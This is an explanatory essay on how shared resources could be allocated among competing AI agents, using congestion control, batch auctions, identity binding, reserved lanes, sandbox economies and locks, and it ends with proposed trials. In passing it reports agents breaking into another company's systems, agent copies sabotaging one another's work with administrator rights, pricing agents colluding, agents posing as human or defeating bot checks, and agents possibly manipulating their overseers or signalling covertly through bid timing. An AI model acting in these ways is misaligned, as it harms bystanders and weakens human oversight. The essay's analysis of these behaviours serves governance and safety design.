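This rule also evens out the senders' shares. Suppose a link can carry 100 packets a second, and one sender uses 80 while another uses 20. The link is full, so both lose packets and halve their rates, to 40 and 10. Both then grow at the same speed until the link is full again, so each gains 25, which takes them to 65 and 35. Another halving and recovery takes them to 57.5 and 42.5. The gap has shrunk from 60 to 30 to 15, and it halves again each time the link fills. If both senders cut their rates by the same amount instead, the gap would stay at 60.

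Jacobson tried the rule on four simultaneous transfers sharing one link, where each one's fair share was about 6 kilobytes a second. With the rule, repeated packets fell from about 4,000 of 11,000 to 89 of 8,281, and the slowest transfer's speed rose from 0.5 to 4.5 kilobytes a second.

### Why senders obey

Few people decide whether to follow this rule. Jacobson and Karels built it into the Berkeley Unix operating system, and it later became a required part of TCP, the internet's main standard for sending data.

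Cheating is possible, though. In *Congestion Control Principles*, Floyd (2000) warned that a company could advertise a "faster TCP" that backed off less than other versions. Rivals would copy it, and the escalation would leave the internet permanently congested. A browser can gain a similar advantage by opening several connections at once. If one browser opens four connections and another opens one, and all five get equal shares of the capacity, the first browser gets 80%. A web standard therefore set a limit of two open connections from a browser to any server.

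One sender that never slows down can block most of the other senders' data. In a simulation that Floyd describes, three senders that followed the rule shared a link with one that didn't. The fourth sender's data then had to pass through a second link with only 9% of the shared link's capacity. As this sender raised its rate from 0.7% to 131.5% of the shared link's capacity, the data that the other three delivered fell from 98.5% of capacity to 2.4%. Its own deliveries never rose above 8.4%, so at high rates most of its traffic hurt the others without helping its owner.

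Jacobson acknowledged that senders can't guarantee fair shares by themselves, because only routers, the machines where traffic meets, have enough information. In *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet*, Floyd and Fall argued that routers should identify and restrict senders that take a disproportionate share. Alizadeh, Balakrishnan and colleagues report that senders increasingly ignore the convention of sharing fairly with TCP, and propose a way of dividing capacity that doesn't depend on which rule a sender's software follows.

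The owner of a job queue could enforce a similar rule on AI agents. In Anthropic's job-queue test, agents requested a place 30 times a second. An agent that halved its rate after every rejection would send less than one request a minute after 11 rejections.

Leaving agents to restrain themselves probably wouldn't work. Reid and colleagues describe simulations by Piatti and colleagues in which language models shared a resource such as a fishery. Given neutral instructions, the models usually depleted it quickly, although they could have sustained it. As in the earlier contest model, one company's restraint also helps its rivals, so Reid and colleagues suggest that the shared system itself should ration the resource or charge for it.

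### Removing the prize for being first

Slowing down doesn't help when whoever arrives first takes the whole prize. In 2015 the economists Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that stock exchanges hold frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, then process them together at a single price.

Suppose a slow firm is offering a share at $40 when news raises its value to $41. On an ordinary exchange, the first trader to accept the offer gains $1. In a batch auction, all the fast traders who see the news can bid together. If one bids $40.50, another gains by bidding $40.60, and competition pushes the price close to $41. The slow firm therefore gets most of the $1, and it may also have time to withdraw its offer.

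In London's speed races, the winner was most often ahead by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. If trading took place in auctions every tenth of a second, a lead of 5 millionths would matter only when news arrived in the last 5 millionths of a second before an auction, about one time in 20,000. Firms would have little reason to keep buying faster equipment, and they could charge investors less to cover losses in races.

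Evidence from real exchanges is limited. Taiwan's stock exchange showed that a large market can run on batch auctions. It held one every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. But that interval was 50 times as long as a tenth of a second, and waiting has a drawback because prices elsewhere keep moving. On the Ethereum-based network Base, shorter auctions cut the fees that bots paid for priority.

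Other exchanges have tried deliberate delays. The American exchange IEX holds incoming orders for 350 millionths of a second, which gives its software time to update certain offers before a faster trader can accept them at an old price. NYSE American copied the delay in 2017 and dropped it in 2019. Neither case was a randomised trial, and traders who disliked the delay could use another exchange, so we can't infer from these cases what would happen if every exchange had a delay.

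A restaurant site could use the same idea by collecting requests for a popular table for ten minutes and then drawing lots, so that someone typing by hand had the same chance as an AI assistant. But if the assistant entered 99 times and the person once, the person's chance would be 1%. The site would therefore need to limit each diner to one entry, which requires knowing which entries belong to the same person.

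### Whose agent is it?

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that agents need shared systems around them as well as better training, just as roads need traffic lights and licence plates as well as trained drivers. Their equivalent of a licence plate is identity binding, which means confirming who a person or company is and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and release it when, for example, someone has a legal claim.

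Different organisations currently hold different parts of the evidence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim had no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene, as *Who Owns This Agent?* points out. The two companies worked out what had happened only when their separate investigations connected.

Giving each agent its own number wouldn't be enough, because one person can run many agents. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, according to Reid and colleagues. A limit of one entry per agent would let the average owner there enter about 88 times.

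Payment companies have begun to identify agents. Mastercard launched a system in Australia in January 2026 that lets the shop and the banks see that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase. The system identifies an agent only when it makes a purchase, so it may miss one that floods a site with searches.

A site that can identify an agent knows whom to limit or sue, but not whether the agent is safe. Chan and colleagues suggest certificates for properties such as how much human oversight an agent has. They also describe a discouraging precedent in which the company TRUSTe issued privacy seals to websites, often without checking the sites. One study found that sites with a seal were less trustworthy than sites without one.

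### Separate lanes and separate markets

Chan and colleagues also propose giving agents their own channel to a site and keeping the ordinary one for people, which could protect bystanders more directly. Suppose a server can answer 100 requests a second, while agents send 1,000 and people send 20. If the server chooses at random, about 10% of each group's requests succeed. If it reserves 20 of its 100 slots for people, all their requests succeed, and the agents' success rate falls only to 8%. The site could also close the agents' channel in an emergency without shutting out people.

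Agents might pretend to be human to use the lane reserved for people. Chan and colleagues propose discouraging this by giving the agents' lane simpler pages and higher request limits. They warned in 2025 that agents might soon use ordinary websites well enough not to need their own lane. By August 2026, Reid and colleagues were reporting that capable agents increasingly defeat the puzzles meant to keep them out. A site that wants separate lanes may therefore need to check identities too.

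*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger form of separation, in which agents trade in "sandbox" economies. These markets are partly closed off from the human economy, and everything that goes in or out passes through a monitored gate. The paper mainly addresses the risk that a network of limited agents could together become as generally capable as people without anyone noticing, but the same barrier could also keep an ordinary bidding war from spreading to the human economy.

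A restaurant with 50 tables could release 30 to a sandbox and keep 20 for people who telephone. The agents couldn't take those 20, however fiercely they competed. Inside the sandbox, the operator could also charge agents for harm to others, as in the earlier contest model.

The sandbox is useful only if its deals affect the outside world, but each connection can also let harm out. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. If the agents book all 30 tables and cancel most of them an hour before dinner, the restaurant still loses money. The restaurant could require a deposit, but other leaks will be harder to predict. Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with prototypes for narrow, controllable uses, though their proposal includes no trial.

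### Locks, and someone to decide

When agents need to change the same thing, engineers can use a simpler tool, an exclusive lock. While one program holds the lock on a file, no other program can change it. Decades of use in databases are good evidence that locks prevent accidental clashes.

Locks can also leave agents waiting forever, as when one agent locks the calendar and waits for the customer list while another locks the customer list and waits for the calendar. Designers can prevent this by making every agent take the locks in the same order, or by making locks expire. Expiry also stops an agent from keeping a resource locked indefinitely. Ticket sites already use it when they hold a seat for a few minutes while the buyer pays.

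A lock would have stopped the three copies on Anthropic's shared server from undoing one another's work halfway through. But it wouldn't have settled whether the program should end up in Rust, Go or TypeScript. After the first copy finished its translation and released the lock, the second could have replaced that translation with its own, and the third could then have replaced the second's. The copies also had administrator rights, so they might have removed any lock kept on that server.

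When orders contradict each other, someone with authority over all of them has to decide which to follow. Software could detect that two agents had replaced each other's work, pause both, and ask their manager to choose. On Anthropic's server, the original Python program could have kept running in the meantime. That would be much better for a program's customers than an hour of sabotage followed by a truce.

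People can't settle every clash, however. If a company has 500 agents and each needs one five-minute decision from a person a day, those decisions take about 42 hours, which is full-time work for more than five people. The company could send people only the conflicts that involve expensive or irreversible actions. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that capable agents might manipulate the people who check them, or act so fast that checking them makes the system uncompetitive.

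Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted automated system could do some of the reviewing, but it might make the same mistakes as the agents. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Even a small rule can help agents that want compatible things. In *Worse Together*, making agents read their messages before placing a group order fixed many failures. Nobody has shown that such a rule works as well when each agent's owner gains from ignoring it.

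### Who can impose the rules

The choice of rule depends on who has authority over the agents. Reid and colleagues divide systems into three tiers. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, as sellers do when they join a marketplace. In open environments, agents interact with unfamiliar parties on the internet, and no central authority sets the rules.

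| Rule | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request limits | The organisation sets them | The shared platform enforces quotas | Each site limits its own traffic |
| Batches | The organisation groups its own jobs | The exchange or marketplace runs them | Each site can batch only its own sales |
| Identity | The organisation labels its agents | The platform requires it for entry | Owners choose whether to provide it |
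| Sandbox | The organisation builds one | Members agree to trade inside it | Nobody can make outsiders stay in |
| Locks | The organisation controls them | The platform controls them | Each resource's owner controls them |
| Human decision | A manager decides | An agreed arbitrator decides | The owners may have nobody in common |

A company can move into a looser tier without noticing. If it builds a help line for people and a customer has an agent contact it instead, the company no longer controls every agent in the conversation.

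In open environments, individual site owners can still do a lot. A library can limit requests to its catalogue without anyone else's agreement, though the agents may then move to a smaller library with no defences.

Identity is harder to establish without a central authority. Reid and colleagues say that technical standards for proving an agent's identity already exist, but that no widely trusted organisation issues the credentials. They compare this with website security, where the service Let's Encrypt made certificates free and automatic. Withdrawing a credential is also difficult, because there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might accept it. Credentials that expire quickly help, but they are awkward for agents that run for months.

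Governments could give some open environments a central authority. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents may need licences for fields such as finance and law, and governments may restrict them to approved protocols or platforms. Such rules would influence companies that want to operate legally, but would do less to control an anonymous agent running on someone's own computer.

### Newcomers, privacy and collusion

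Congestion control works well for newcomers. Suppose one sender is using all 100 units of a link when another arrives. After two rounds in which both halve their rates and then raise them by equal amounts, the first sender has 62.5 units and the newcomer has 37.5. The newcomer needs no reputation and pays no entry fee, and the same can be true with batches and locks.

Identity checks and certificates can cost a small company much more per sale than a large one. If certification costs $10,000, it adds 1 cent per sale for a company that makes a million sales, but $100 per sale for one that makes 100. Favouring agents with long records puts newcomers at a similar disadvantage.

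Identifying who is behind an agent creates the greatest privacy risk. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers, and that leaked records could help attackers choose valuable targets. A request limit can work with much less information. For some purposes, an agent could prove that a real person is responsible for it without naming that person. Reid and colleagues describe similar methods that let an agent prove it has enough money without revealing its owner's bank balance.

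Rules that help agents cooperate can also help them collude. Suppose ten shops use agents to sell the same product, and each earns $10 a day while prices stay high. A shop that cuts its price earns $18 that day. If the other shops can see who did it, they can target that shop's customers until it earns only $2 a day. Over ten days, it makes $36 instead of $100, so its agent has good reason to keep the price high. If the marketplace hides sellers' identities from each other, the other shops can punish the cut only by starting a price war with everyone.

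A marketplace could record who owns each agent but show the names only to its own staff and to courts. This would protect privacy, though it wouldn't prevent all collusion, since Anthropic's pricing agents matched prices using only a public list of offers. Limiting agents to fixed message formats would give them fewer ways to agree secretly, but as Reid and colleagues point out, agents could still signal each other through the size or timing of their bids. The marketplace would also have to watch for prices that rise together, and it may be reluctant to if it earns a percentage of every sale.

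### A trial on a booking site

A booking site could test the main rules against one another. For several months, it could choose one of four arrangements at random each day:

- no special rule
- a published request that agents slow down after each rejection
- the same limit, enforced by the server
- the enforced limit plus a reserved lane for people.

The agents should belong to rival companies, because Reid and colleagues expect failures such as collusion only when the owners' interests really differ. On some days, researchers should add an agent that uses many accounts and ignores every request to slow down.

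The main results would be the share of people booking by hand who get a table, how long they wait, and what they pay. If the published request protected them nearly as well as the enforced limit, even with the rule-breaking agent present, voluntary protocols could be useful on the open internet. If that agent undid the benefit, sites would need to enforce the limit themselves. If people did well only with the reserved lane, slowing the agents down wouldn't be enough.

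A second trial could test for collusion in a marketplace where sellers' agents set prices. On randomly chosen days, the sellers could see who owned each rival agent, and on the others only the marketplace could. The sellers' costs would have to stay the same in both conditions. If buyers paid more on the days when sellers could identify one another, the marketplace should hide the owners' names from sellers.
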